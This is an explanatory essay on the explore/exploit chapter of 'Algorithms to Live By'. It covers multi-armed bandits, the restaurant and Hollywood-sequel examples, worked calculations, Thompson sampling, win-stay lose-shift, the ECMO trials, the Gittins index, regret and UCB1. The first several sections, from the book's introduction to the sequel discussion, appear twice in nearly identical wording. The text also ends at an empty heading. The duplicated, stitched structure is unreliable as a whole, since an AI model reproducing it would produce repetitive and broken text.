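# Explore or exploit in Christian and Griffiths' "Algorithms to Live By"

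## The book, the slot machines and the restaurant

*Algorithms to Live By: The Computer Science of Human Decisions* (2016) is a popular science book by Brian Christian, a writer who studied computer science and philosophy, and Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley. The second of its eleven chapters, "Explore/Exploit: The Latest vs. the Greatest", is about when to try something new and when to stick with what already works, a choice people face with restaurants, music, friends and jobs.

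Christian and Griffiths start from the fact that people have limited time and information, which creates problems that feel peculiarly human, such as where to live, whom to marry and what to do about a messy desk. They argue that computers face the same limits, so computer scientists have often studied similar problems and occasionally solved them. In *Brian Christian on computer science algorithms that tackle fundamental and universal problems*, by Wiblin and Harris (2018), an interview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christian said that readers sometimes get a plain instruction with a known rate of success. More often the parallel is looser, and they get a vocabulary and a feel for what good solutions look like. Both rest on a view of rationality that takes into account the time and effort of thinking, so a quick, rough decision can be the rational one.

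The previous chapter covers what mathematicians call optimal stopping. Its standard case is a flat-hunter in a tight market, who must take each flat on sight or lose it. The flat-hunter has the best chance of getting the very best flat by looking at the first 37 per cent without taking any, then taking the first that beats them all. Unlike the flat-hunter, who chooses only once, a diner will choose again tomorrow and can go back to last week's restaurant. In a joint interview with Christian, Next Big Idea Club's *Why You Should Stop Agonizing Over Decisions, According to Computer Science*, Griffiths described an explore/exploit problem as one in which someone chooses among some options now and later chooses again among the same options or very similar ones.

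### The row of slot machines

Exploring means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is, while exploiting means choosing the option that looks best given what one already knows. "Exploitation" has a negative meaning in ordinary English, and Christian remarked to Wiblin and Harris that the language is biased in favour of exploring. The word carries no blame here, and the examples of exploiting in *Algorithms to Live By* are pleasant, such as a family gathering for the holidays or a band playing its greatest hits to devoted fans.

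Computer scientists study the tension between exploring and exploiting through the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler in a casino faces a long row of machines. Some pay out more often than others, but the gambler can only find out which by playing. The problem is how to play so as to leave with as much money as possible. Suri (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits*, a set of lecture notes that follows the chapter closely, gives the standard version. There are K machines and T rounds. In each round the gambler picks one machine, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and learns nothing about what the other machines would have paid. Each machine has its own odds, which stay the same throughout, and no pull affects any other.

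In a casino, a bad choice of slot machine is easy to recover from. A gambler who puts in a dollar can lose only that dollar, sees the result at once, and can move to the next machine without penalty. Choosing a restaurant for dinner is fairly similar, but Christian conceded in the same interview that choosing a career often isn't.

Suppose the gambler has played one machine fifteen times and won nine times, and has played another twice and won once. The averages are 60 per cent and 50 per cent, so the first machine is the better bet for a single last pull. But two pulls are very little evidence. If the gambler began by treating every payout rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, there is still about a 35 per cent chance that the second machine pays more than 60 per cent of the time. Whether it is worth a few pulls to find out also depends on how long the gambler plans to stay.

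The horizon is the number of choices still to come in which a discovery can be of use. Christian and Griffiths call it the interval, and their slogan in *Algorithms to Live By* is "The interval makes the strategy." The exact balance between exploring and exploiting for a given horizon is hard to find. Christian tells how British mathematicians in the Second World War joked about dropping the problem over Germany to waste the enemy's brainpower. The chapter's central advice is to explore early and exploit late, which requires none of the algorithms that came out of later work on the problem.

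### Early nights and last nights

Christian and Griffiths illustrate the advice with restaurants, and quote the data scientist Chris Stucchio, who tries more new places when he moves to a city than when he is about to leave. Roemer (2025), in *Explore Vs. Exploit*, a university lecture built around the chapter, gives Stucchio's account of living in Pune, India. When he arrived, he ate everywhere that looked safe. When he was about to leave, he went back to his old favourites. Even if he had found somewhere slightly better, he would have eaten there only once or twice, so he saw no reason to take the risk.

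In his 80,000 Hours interview, Christian gave three reasons for this pattern, using the example of someone whose employer sends them to Spain for a year.

- **The chance of a discovery falls.** The restaurant they visit on the first night is bound to be the best they have been to in Spain. The next one has a 50 per cent chance of beating it, and the odds go on getting worse.
- **The value of a discovery falls.** A newcomer who finds an incredible restaurant in the first week has a year in which to enjoy it. In the last week the same find is good for a few dinners.
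- **The value of the favourite rises.** By the end of the year it is the best of a long list, where in the second week it was the best of a handful.

If the newcomer tries restaurants in no particular order, the chance that the next one is the best so far falls quickly, from one in ten for the tenth to one in a hundred for the hundredth. Someone who ate at a new place every night for a year would find a new favourite between six and seven times on average, counting the first night, with about four of those in the first thirty days.

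Two of these reasons are the same, because a new place becomes less likely to beat the favourite only when the newcomer has found a better favourite. Suppose the newcomer finds a good restaurant in January and nothing better by December. If the newcomer knew from the start how much the city's restaurants vary, an untried one is as likely to beat the favourite in December as it was in January. But the number of dinners left has shrunk, whatever the newcomer found.

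Christian said that the chance and the value of a discovery "can only go down". That holds as long as the restaurants stay the same. In a later interview, recorded in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Invest Like the Best*, he gave a counterexample in which a favourite place hires a new line cook and the burgers get worse. A new restaurant then has less to beat, and exploring can become worthwhile again. The same happens if the diner gets bored.

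### How many nights does it take?

For example, a diner might have n nights left in town and a favourite restaurant worth 0.6 a night on a scale from 0 to 1. The one untried restaurant is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and a single visit reveals its value.

Staying with the favourite yields 0.6n. Trying the new place yields only 0.5 on average on the first night, but from then on the diner can eat at whichever place is better. There is a 60 per cent chance that the new one is worse, in which case the diner goes back to 0.6 a night. There is a 40 per cent chance that it is better, and then its value lies between 0.6 and 1, or 0.8 on average. Each later night is therefore worth

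0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

and the whole stay is worth 0.5 + 0.68(n − 1). With two nights left, trying the new place yields 1.18 against 1.20 for staying put. With three it yields 1.86 against 1.80. So the new place is worth a visit from three nights on, even though it is probably worse than the favourite. The diner has to put up with a bad dinner only once, and can repeat a good one.

If the favourite is instead worth 0.9, the new place has only a 10 per cent chance of beating it, and wins by only 0.05 on average when it does. Trying it therefore brings an expected loss of 0.4 on the first night and an expected gain of 0.005 on each later night. Eighty later nights would only offset the loss, so the visit is worthwhile only if at least 82 nights remain, including the first. In general, for a favourite worth v (at least 0.5), the expected loss on the first night is v − 0.5 and the expected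 gain on each later night is (1 − v)²/2.

| Value of the favourite | Expected cost on the first night | Expected gain on each later night | Trying pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 3 nights |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 6 nights |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 17 nights |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 82 nights |

The advice to "explore early" is incomplete because the choice also depends on how good the current favourite is. Someone with two months left in town and a superb favourite restaurant should keep going there, while someone with three days left and a mediocre favourite should try others.

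Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, asked Christian how many days of a two-week holiday to spend exploring. Christian said he would love to name a threshold, but that it probably depends on how many restaurants the town has and how much they vary in quality. In the imaginary town, which has plenty of untried places, the diner can decide by how good the favourite is instead of counting days. With fourteen nights left, the diner should try somewhere new unless the favourite is worth more than about 0.79. That threshold is about 0.73 with seven nights left, 0.59 with two, and about 0.95 with a whole year. The calculation for a single new place still works when there are many, because once exploring stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again, as fewer nights remain and the favourite never gets worse.

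Christian was right to hedge, though, because these figures depend heavily on how much restaurants vary in quality. If every untried place were worth between 0.4 and 0.6, the average would still be 0.5, but a diner with a favourite worth 0.6 would have no reason to leave it, however long the stay. And if it took three visits to judge a restaurant, trying a new one would mean risking three worse meals instead of one.

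Shriya Bang raises a more practical worry in Spiegeloog's *The Explore-Exploit Dilemma* (2023). She doesn't know how long she will stay in Amsterdam, so she wonders whether to explore new cafés or exploit the ones she has found. For a decision about a single new café, a reasonable guess at the average length of her stay is enough, because the gain from a discovery grows in proportion to the nights left. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for someone who can't even guess whether they will stay two weeks or ten years.

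### Hollywood's sequels

If the horizon determines the strategy, we should be able to infer someone's horizon from their strategy. Christian and Griffiths try this on the film industry. The ten highest-grossing films of the year included two sequels in 1981, three in 1991, five in 2001 and eight in 2011, according to the figures that Roemer takes from the chapter. A new film is a risk but may create a following that lasts for years, while a sequel already has a following. So the studios are exploiting, and Christian and Griffiths suggest that they do so because they think they are near the end of their interval.

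Christian still liked the argument in the later interview. He added that cinema ticket sales are declining and that one could read a company's cuts to research and development in the same way, according to Moontower Meta's notes. The sequel counts in those notes (six by 1990 and eight by 2000) are well above the book's. One count per decade is also weak evidence. KQED finds four sequels or franchise films in the top ten of 1983, more than the book's three for 1991.

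The inference holds only if the studios are solving the bandit problem well and the observer knows what the machines pay. I think it is weakest on the second condition.

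## The book, the slot machines and the restaurant

*Algorithms to Live By: The Computer Science of Human Decisions* (2016) is a popular science book by Brian Christian, a writer who studied computer science and philosophy, and Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley. The second of its eleven chapters, "Explore/Exploit: The Latest vs. the Greatest", is about when to try something new and when to stick with what already works. People face that choice with restaurants, music, friends and jobs.

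Christian and Griffiths begin with problems that feel peculiarly human and arise because people have limited time and information, such as where to live, whom to marry and what to do about a messy desk. They argue that computers run into the same limits, so computer scientists have often studied problems with the same structure and occasionally solved them. In *Brian Christian on computer science algorithms that tackle fundamental and universal problems*, by Wiblin and Harris (2018), an interview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christian said that readers sometimes get a plain instruction with a known rate of success. More often the parallel is looser, and they get a vocabulary and a feel for what good solutions look like. Both kinds of help rest on a view of rationality that takes into account the time and effort of thinking, so a quick, rough decision can be the rational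 one.

The previous chapter is about optimal stopping. Its standard case is a flat-hunter in a tight market, who must take each flat on sight or lose it. For the best chance of getting the very best flat, the flat-hunter should look at the first 37 per cent without taking any, then take the first that beats them all. The flat-hunter chooses only once, whereas a diner chooses again tomorrow and can go back to last week's restaurant. In a joint interview with Christian, Next Big Idea Club's *Why You Should Stop Agonizing Over Decisions, According to Computer Science*, Griffiths said the defining feature of an explore/exploit problem is that you choose among some options now and later choose again among the same options or very similar ones.

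### The row of slot machines

To explore is to choose an option partly to learn how good it is. To exploit is to choose the option that looks best based on what one already knows. "Exploitation" has a negative meaning in ordinary English, and Christian remarked in his interview with Wiblin and Harris that the language is biased in favour of exploring. Here the word implies no blame, and the examples of exploiting in *Algorithms to Live By* are pleasant, such as a family gathering for the holidays or a band playing its greatest hits to devoted fans.

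Computer scientists study the tension between exploring and exploiting through the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a long row of slot machines. Some pay out more often than others, but the gambler can only find out which by playing. The gambler's aim is to leave with as much money as possible. *Multi-Armed Bandits* (Suri, 2020), a set of lecture notes that follows the chapter closely, gives the standard version. There are K machines and T rounds. In each round the gambler picks one machine, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and learns nothing about what the other machines would have paid. Each machine has its own fixed odds, and no pull affects any other.

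A gambler who puts a dollar in a slot machine can lose only that dollar, sees the result at once, and can switch machines without penalty. Choosing a restaurant is fairly similar, but Christian conceded in the 80,000 Hours interview that choosing a career often isn't.

Suppose the gambler has played one machine fifteen times and won nine times, and has played another twice and won once. The averages are 60 per cent and 50 per cent, so the first machine is the better bet if the gambler has only one pull left. But two pulls are very little evidence. If the gambler began by treating every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, there is still about a 35 per cent chance that the second machine pays more than 60 per cent of the time. Whether it is worth a few pulls to find out depends on how long the gambler plans to stay, as well as on the record of wins and losses.

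The horizon is the number of choices still to come, over which a discovery can be of use. Christian and Griffiths call it the interval, and their slogan in *Algorithms to Live By* is "The interval makes the strategy." Finding the exact balance between exploring and exploiting for a given horizon is hard. Christian likes to tell how British mathematicians in the Second World War joked about dropping the problem over Germany to waste the enemy's brainpower. The chapter's central advice is to explore early and exploit late, which requires none of the algorithms that came out of later work on the problem.

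### Early nights and last nights

Christian and Griffiths illustrate the advice with restaurants, and quote the data scientist Chris Stucchio, who tries more new places when he moves to a city than when he is about to leave it. *Explore Vs. Exploit* (Roemer, 2025), a university lecture that follows the chapter, includes Stucchio's account of living in Pune, India. When he arrived, he ate everywhere that didn't look dangerous. When he was about to leave, he went back to his old favourites. He reasoned that even if he found somewhere slightly better, he would eat there only once or twice, so it wasn't worth the risk.

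Christian gave 80,000 Hours three reasons for this pattern, using the example of someone who takes a work transfer to Spain for a year. First, discoveries become less likely. The newcomer's first restaurant is bound to be the best they have tried in Spain, the second has a 50 per cent chance of beating it, and the odds keep getting worse. Second, discoveries become less valuable, because an incredible restaurant found in the first week can provide a year of dinners, while one found in the last week can provide only a few. Third, the favourite improves, because by the end of the year it has been chosen from a long list instead of the handful tried by the second week.

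The odds of finding a new favourite fall quickly. If the newcomer tries restaurants in random order, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. Someone who ate at a new place every night for a year would find a new favourite between six and seven times on average, counting the first night. About four of those would come in the first thirty days.

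Two of Christian's reasons are the same reason. A new place becomes less likely to beat the favourite only because the favourite has improved. Suppose the newcomer finds a good restaurant in January and nothing better by December. If the newcomer knew from the start how much the city's restaurants vary, an untried one is as likely to beat the favourite in December as it was in January. But the newcomer has fewer dinners left by then, whatever they have found.

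Christian said that the chance and the value of a discovery "can only go down". That holds as long as the restaurants stay the same. In a later interview, recorded in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Invest Like the Best*, he gave a counterexample in which a favourite place gets a new line cook and the burgers are not as good. The favourite is then easier to beat, so exploring can become worthwhile again. The same happens if the diner gets bored.

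### How many nights does it take?

For example, a diner has n nights left in town and a favourite restaurant worth 0.6 a night, on a scale from 0 to 1. The one untried restaurant is equally likely to have any value on that scale, and a single visit reveals which.

Staying with the favourite yields 0.6n. Trying the new place yields only 0.5 on average on the first night, but from then on the diner can eat at whichever place is better. There is a 60 per cent chance that the new one is worse, in which case the diner goes back to 0.6 a night. There is a 40 per cent chance that it is better, and then its value lies between 0.6 and 1, or 0.8 on average. Each later night is therefore worth

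0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

and the whole stay is worth 0.5 + 0.68(n − 1). With two nights left, trying the new place yields 1.18 against 1.20 for staying put. With three it yields 1.86 against 1.80. So the new place is worth a visit from three nights on, even though it is probably worse than the favourite. The diner has to put up with a bad dinner only once, and can repeat a good one.

If the favourite is worth 0.9 instead, the new place has only a 10 per cent chance of beating it, and by only 0.05 on average when it does. Trying the new place therefore has an expected loss of 0.4 on the first night and an expected gain of 0.005 on each later night. It takes 80 later nights to make up the loss, so the visit is worthwhile only if there are at least 82 nights in total, including the first. In general, for a favourite worth v (at least 0.5), the expected loss is v − 0.5 tonight and the expected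 gain is (1 − v)²/2 on every night after.

| Value of the favourite | Expected cost on the first night | Expected gain on each later night | Trying pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 3 nights |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 6 nights |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 17 nights |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 82 nights |

The advice to "explore early" is incomplete because the choice also depends on how good the current favourite is. Someone with two months left in town should keep going to a superb favourite restaurant, but someone with three days left should still try others if the favourite is mediocre.

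Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, asked Christian how many days of a two-week holiday to spend exploring. Christian said he would love to name a threshold, but that it probably depends on how many restaurants the town has and how much their quality varies. In the imaginary town, which has plenty of untried places, the answer is a threshold for the favourite's value rather than a fixed number of days. With fourteen nights left, the diner should try somewhere new unless the favourite is worth more than about 0.79. The threshold is about 0.73 with seven nights left, 0.59 with two, and about 0.95 with a whole year. Once exploring stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again, because the number of nights left only falls and the favourite never gets worse. The calculation for a single new place therefore still works when there are many.

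Christian was right to hedge, because these figures depend heavily on how much the restaurants vary in quality. If every untried place in town were worth between 0.4 and 0.6, the average would still be 0.5, but a diner with a favourite worth 0.6 would have no reason to leave it, however long the stay. And if it took three visits to judge a restaurant, trying a new one would put three meals at risk instead of one.

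Shriya Bang, writing in Spiegeloog's *The Explore-Exploit Dilemma* (2023), raises a more practical worry. She doesn't know how long she will stay in Amsterdam, so she doesn't know whether to explore new cafés or exploit the ones she has found. For a single new café, this uncertainty matters less than one might expect. The gain from a discovery grows in proportion to the nights left, so she can use a reasonable guess at the average length of her stay instead of a departure date. The problem is more serious for someone who can't even guess whether the stay will last two weeks or ten years.

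### Hollywood's sequels

If the horizon determines the strategy, we should be able to infer someone's horizon from their strategy. Christian and Griffiths try this on the film industry. According to figures that Roemer repeats, the ten highest-grossing films of the year included two sequels in 1981, three in 1991, five in 2001 and eight in 2011. A brand-new film is risky but may create a following, while a sequel already has one. So the studios are exploiting, and Christian and Griffiths suggest that they do so because they think they are near the end of their interval and want to use their best options before it ends.

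According to Moontower Meta's notes, Christian still liked the argument in the later interview. He added that cinema ticket sales are in fact declining, and that a company's cuts to research and development could be read the same way. The sequel counts in those notes (six by 1990 and eight by 2000) are much higher than the book's. One count per decade is also weak evidence. KQED lists four sequels or franchise films in the top ten of 1983, more than the book's three for 1991.

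The inference assumes that the studios play the bandit problem well and, which is harder to accept, that the observer knows what the machines pay. The diner whose favourite is worth 0.9 and who has eighty nights to go is right to eat there every evening, but an onlooker who thought the favourite was worth 0.6 would conclude that the diner was leaving within two days. Similarly, a studio that expects to last for ever will still make sequels if they pay well enough. Fortune (2016) explains the trend this way, without mentioning a short future. It says that studios keep betting on familiar titles because these fill the list of top earners. Five of the ten biggest films of 2016 up to that September were sequels, and two more were spin-offs from superhero franchises.

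The sequels may reflect the horizons of studio heads rather than that of the film industry. A studio head who expects to keep the job for three years has a three-year horizon, regardless of what happens to the industry.

Another problem is that a list of top earners records what audiences paid to see, not what studios chose to release. In casino terms, the releases are the pulls and the box office is the winnings, so a studio's strategy shows in what it releases. Follows, in *Are there more movie sequels than there used to be?*, looked at both, using 58,900 feature films released in the United States between 1974 and 2023. Sequels took 11.7 per cent of the North American box office in the 1990s and an average of 41.7 per cent from 2014 to 2023. But their share of releases was twice as high in the late 1980s as in the 2010s. In 2023 they made up less than 5 per cent of releases and took 45.8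 per cent of the box office.

On that evidence, box-office success has shifted to sequels far more clearly than film production has. This doesn't quite refute Christian and Griffiths, because the count includes every small independent film, and those could easily hide a turn towards sequels at the half-dozen biggest studios. The share of those studios' budgets that goes to original films would be a better test.

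## From win-stay, lose-shift to upper confidence bounds, 1933 to 2002

"Explore early" is advice about a whole stay, but it doesn't specify which machine to play next. Mathematicians spent about seventy years finding good rules for that choice.

William R. Thompson proposed the first such rule in 1933, for dividing patients between two treatments while doctors are still learning about both. Each treatment goes to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is better. Computer scientists apply the same rule to slot machines and call it Thompson sampling. The gambler in the previous section had won nine times out of fifteen on one machine and once out of two on another. If every payout rate was equally likely at the start, there is about a 38 per cent chance that the second machine is better, so a gambler following Thompson's rule would play it with that probability. Further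 losses on the second machine would lower the probability but never bring it to zero.

In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Christian said that this early work was overlooked until much later. It has since become popular again, and Gutin and Farias, in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, credit Thompson sampling with starting a revival of methods that use prior beliefs about the machines.

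### Stay after a win, switch after a loss

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, studied the problem with two coins of unknown bias, where each head wins a dollar. Under his first rule, win-stay, lose-shift, the player starts with either coin, keeps it after a head and switches after a tail.

Suppose one slot machine pays 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The gambler stays on the better machine for 3.3 pulls on average before a loss, and on the worse one for only 1.4. So 70 per cent of the pulls go to the better machine, and the average payout is

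0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

against 0.50 for random play and 0.70 for the better machine alone. The rule beats random play whenever the two machines differ, though not always by much. With machines that pay 90 and 80 per cent of the time, it averages 86.7 per cent, while random play averages 85. Robbins worked out that the rule never costs more than 17.2 cents a toss in the long run, compared with up to 50 cents for choosing a coin at random and sticking to it.

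Staying after a win makes sense, because the gambler has just learned something good about a machine that already seemed worth playing. Switching after one loss is too hasty. Suri gives the example of a diner who has had a hundred wonderful meals at a restaurant and then a disappointing one. The rule would send the diner elsewhere, regardless of the hundred good meals or how many dinners are left. Even after a million pulls, the gambler still plays the worse machine 30 per cent of the time.

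Robbins proved a stronger result in the same paper, although Christian said that beating chance was as much as anyone could prove at the time. In Robbins's second rule, the gambler sets aside increasingly rare rounds in advance for testing each machine, such as rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on for the first and 2, 20, 200 and so on for the second. In every other round, the gambler plays the machine with the better average so far. The gambler's long-run average then equals that of the better machine, because the tests never stop but take up a share of the rounds that shrinks toward zero.

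Doctors later used a method related to win-stay, lose-shift to choose treatments for newborn babies. In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for babies whose lungs were failing. They chose each baby's treatment as if drawing a ball from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. After each result, they added a ball for the treatment the baby had received if it survived, or for the other treatment if it died. The first baby had ECMO and survived, and the second had conventional treatment and died. The next ten all had ECMO and survived.

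Critics objected that one baby on conventional treatment was far too little evidence to change medical practice. Others thought that even one was too many if the doctors already believed ECMO was better. Enough doubt remained that other researchers ran more trials. In the first phase of a Boston trial published in 1989, four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died and all nine on ECMO survived. In a British trial published in 1996, 54 of 92 babies died on conventional treatment and 30 of 93 died on ECMO. The Michigan rule protected the babies in its own trial, but the evidence it produced was so weak that many more babies received the worse treatment in later trials.

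Christian thought ECMO suited this kind of method because doctors find out quickly whether the treatment has worked. Few trials have followed the ECMO example. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, a review published in 2015, a year before *Algorithms to Live By*, found that researchers had used little of the theory in real trials, even though trials were its standard motivating example.

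### Working backwards from the last pull

Richard Bellman found a way to calculate the best possible play, a result Christian dates to 1957. The gambler first works out what to do on the last pull for every possible record of earlier wins and losses. The gambler then uses those answers to work out the second-to-last pull, and so on back to the first.

Suppose one machine is known to pay 60 per cent of the time and the other is untried, with every payout rate equally likely. On the last pull the gambler should choose the known machine. With two pulls left, trying the new machine yields 0.5 on average at once. After a win, the gambler would put its payout rate at two thirds and play it again. After a loss, the estimate would be one third and the gambler would go to the known machine. The two pulls are therefore worth

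0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.13

against 1.20 for playing the known machine twice. With three pulls it is 1.78 against 1.80, and with four it is 2.43 against 2.40. So the new machine is worth trying from four pulls on. The diner in the previous section needed only three nights because a single visit revealed exactly how good a restaurant was, while a single pull reveals much less.

Exact solutions like this one are the source of Christian's advice to do most of one's exploring early. But the gambler has to know the number of machines and pulls in advance, and the calculation grows quickly. With up to 100 pulls, two machines allow about 4.6 million different records of wins and losses, and five machines allow about 47 trillion.

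### The price of an untried machine

In the 1970s the consumer-goods company Unilever asked the mathematician John Gittins for help with its drug research. Christian says the company wanted to know how to divide its money between developing new drugs and marketing profitable ones, while Suri says it wanted an efficient way to find out which of several chemical compounds worked.

Unilever hoped to exist for ever, so there was no last pull to work backwards from. Gittins assumed instead that the game goes on indefinitely and that each payout is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. With a discount of 0.99, a dollar tomorrow is worth 99 cents today. A gambler can also read this as a 1 per cent chance that the game ends after each pull, so that it lasts 100 pulls on average. With a discount of 0.75, it lasts four.

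Gittins then valued each machine separately. The Gittins index of a machine is the guaranteed payout per play that would make the gambler indifferent between taking it and playing the machine. The gambler may play the uncertain machine for a while and switch to the guaranteed payout later. Weber points out in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* that the gambler then has no reason to switch back, having learned nothing new about the machine while not playing it.

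For example, suppose the discount is 0.75 and nobody has played the machine. Every payout rate is equally likely, so the chance of winning the first k pulls is 1/(k + 1). One simple plan is to play until the first loss and then take the guaranteed payout for good. The discounted winnings from the machine are

1/2 + 0.75/3 + 0.75²/4 + … ≈ 1.131

and the discounted number of pulls is

1 + 0.75/2 + 0.75²/3 + … ≈ 1.848

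Dividing the first by the second gives 0.612 per pull, so the gambler should turn down any guaranteed payout below that. A slightly better plan, in which the gambler keeps playing after a loss if there have been enough wins, raises the figure to 0.6211, which is the index.

Yet an untried machine pays only half the time on average. The extra 0.12 comes from the gambler's freedom to leave a bad machine early and stay on a good one. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, proved that if two machines have the same expected payout, this premium is larger for the more uncertain one. The premium also grows as the gambler values future payouts more. At a discount factor of 0.9, Weber's table gives an untried machine an index of 0.7029, so the gambler should prefer it to a machine known to win 70% of the time. Christian and Griffiths take this as a rigorous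 reason to prefer the unknown, provided there is time to use what one learns.

Published tables of the index are easy to misread. The one in *Gittens Index*, a page on statistics.com, lists 0.6211 for one win and one loss and 0.7465 for two wins and one loss. But 0.6211 is the value calculated above for a machine with no record. The table's labels seem to be the parameters of the gambler's beliefs, which both start at one before the first pull, so each label is one higher than the actual number of wins or losses. The correct value for two wins and one loss is 0.6607.

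Weber makes the same slip in an example about two drugs, though it doesn't affect his conclusion. Read correctly, his figures give a drug with one success and two failures an index of 0.5163, and a drug with five successes and six failures an index of 0.5156. So the doctor should try the first drug next, although its expected success rate is lower (40 per cent against 46).

Gittins proved that always playing the machine with the highest index maximizes the expected total of discounted payouts. According to Christian, Gittins had expected only a good approximation. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that a colleague, when asked what he would say if told the problem had been solved, replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

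The theorem has strict conditions, however. The discount must be geometric, meaning each round of delay reduces a payout's value by the same proportion. Christian noted that people often don't discount that way. Switching machines must also carry no penalty. If leaving a job and returning to it both carry penalties, someone who tries another job may incur both, and a separate index for each job no longer settles which to choose. The index is also hard to calculate, although a single table, like the one in the book, can serve every problem with the same discount and starting beliefs.

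Scully and Terenin (2025) write in *The Gittins Index* that many people still see the index as mainly of theoretical importance because it is exactly optimal for only a limited class of problems. They argue that it is also a good starting point for problems where it isn't optimal, such as choosing which expensive experiment to run next or preventing very long waits in a queue. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) lists other recent uses, including security games and searches with travel costs.

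Scully and Terenin's simplest example has no discounting. A player already has a prize worth 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes, but may keep only one prize. The first box is equally likely to contain 14 or nothing. The second has a one in five chance of containing 18 and is otherwise empty. If the player could open only one box, the first would be better, with an expected result of 11 against 10.6. But the first box stops being worth opening once the player has a prize worth 12, and the second only at 13, so the second has the higher index. Opening the second box first, and the other only if it is empty, yields 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for the reverse order.

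### Counting regret

In 1985 Robbins returned to the problem with Tze Leung Lai. They measured a strategy by its regret, the gap between what gamblers earned and what they would have earned on average by always playing the best machine. Regret can be calculated without discounting future payoffs.

Lai and Robbins proved that even with the best all-purpose strategies, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls. Going from 100 pulls to 1,000 adds about as much regret as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gambler keeps making mistakes, because staying sure about a machine means checking it now and then, but the mistakes become rarer. For the 70 and 30 per cent machines, Lai and Robbins's formula implies about 20 pulls of the worse machine in the first thousand and 41 in the first million.

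Exploring for a fixed period and then committing permanently does much worse in the long run. Suppose the gambler pulls each of these two machines five times and then stays with whichever won more often, choosing at random if they tie. There is about a 10 per cent chance of choosing the worse machine, which lowers the average payoff of every later pull by 0.4. The expected loss is therefore about 0.04 per later pull, so regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls. Christian called this linear regret.

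That criticism applies to a trial period whose length stays the same however long the game. Suri shows that a gambler who knows the horizon can use a longer trial period for a longer game, and regret then grows no faster than roughly the two-thirds power of the horizon. A game a thousand times longer then has at most about a hundred times the regret. The criticism is therefore no objection to exploring early on a two-week holiday, though it has more force against settling on a favourite café for life after a week.

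Another option is to keep trying machines at random, but less and less often. Christian suggested starting with a 20 per cent chance of a random choice and multiplying it by 0.99 each day, though he wasn't sure of the exact schedule. This chance falls so fast that it produces only 20 random choices on average, even over an infinite number of days, so the gambler may settle on the wrong machine for good. A chance proportional to one over the number of days can avoid this.

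### Optimism as arithmetic

In 2002 Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published a simple rule called UCB1, which achieves logarithmic regret without random choices. It gives each machine an upper confidence bound, the top of the range of values that the evidence so far leaves plausible. The gambler tries every machine once and from then on plays the one with the highest score:

average payout so far + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

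Here n is the total number of pulls so far, nⱼ is the number of pulls of that machine, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a diner has been to one restaurant ten times, with an average of 0.7, and to another twice, with an average of 0.5. After these twelve visits, the first scores 0.7 + √(2 ln 12 / 10) = 1.40 and the second scores 0.5 + √(2 ln 12 / 2) = 2.08, so the diner should go to the second. If the second kept averaging 0.5, the diner would visit it five more times before returning to the first. Both scores are above 1, the highest value a restaurant can have, so with this little evidence they are useful only for ranking.

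This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, the principle of ranking options by how good they might plausibly be. It works because a diner who expects too much of a restaurant goes there and finds out, while one who expects too little stays away and may never discover the mistake. Christian and Griffiths conclude from this that "optimism is the best prevention for regret".

The Gittins index leads to similar advice when the gambler is patient. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proved this for machines whose payouts follow a bell curve. As the discount approaches 1, the index approaches a high percentile of the gambler's beliefs about the machine's average payout. At a discount of 0.99, this is roughly the 99th percentile.

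But the theorem about UCB1 is much narrower than the slogan. For two machines, it guarantees that expected regret after n plays is at most 8 ln n divided by the difference between their payout rates, plus a small constant. For the 70 and 30 per cent machines, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Expected regret after 1,000 pulls | Expected regret after 1,000,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 200 | 200,000 |
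| Win-stay, lose-shift | 120 | 120,000 |
| Five pulls of each, then commit | 41 | 39,500 |
| UCB1, guaranteed maximum | 140 | 278 |
| Lai and Robbins's long-run minimum | 8 | 16 |

UCB1's guarantee is impressive after a million pulls, but few people will choose among the same restaurants even a thousand times. After a thousand pulls, the guarantee is weaker than what win-stay, lose-shift achieves, although UCB1 usually does much better than its guarantee.

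UCB1 also ignores the horizon. On the diner's last night in town, it would still recommend the restaurant averaging 0.5 over the one averaging 0.7, even though the diner could not use anything learned there.

The guarantee also assumes that losses are limited, as they are in a casino. Christian conceded that if a machine might explode and kill the gambler, the bottom of the plausible range matters too. The regret in the theorem is an average shortfall in winnings, so a gambler can follow UCB1 perfectly and still have an unlucky night or feel regret in the ordinary sense.

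### When the machines change

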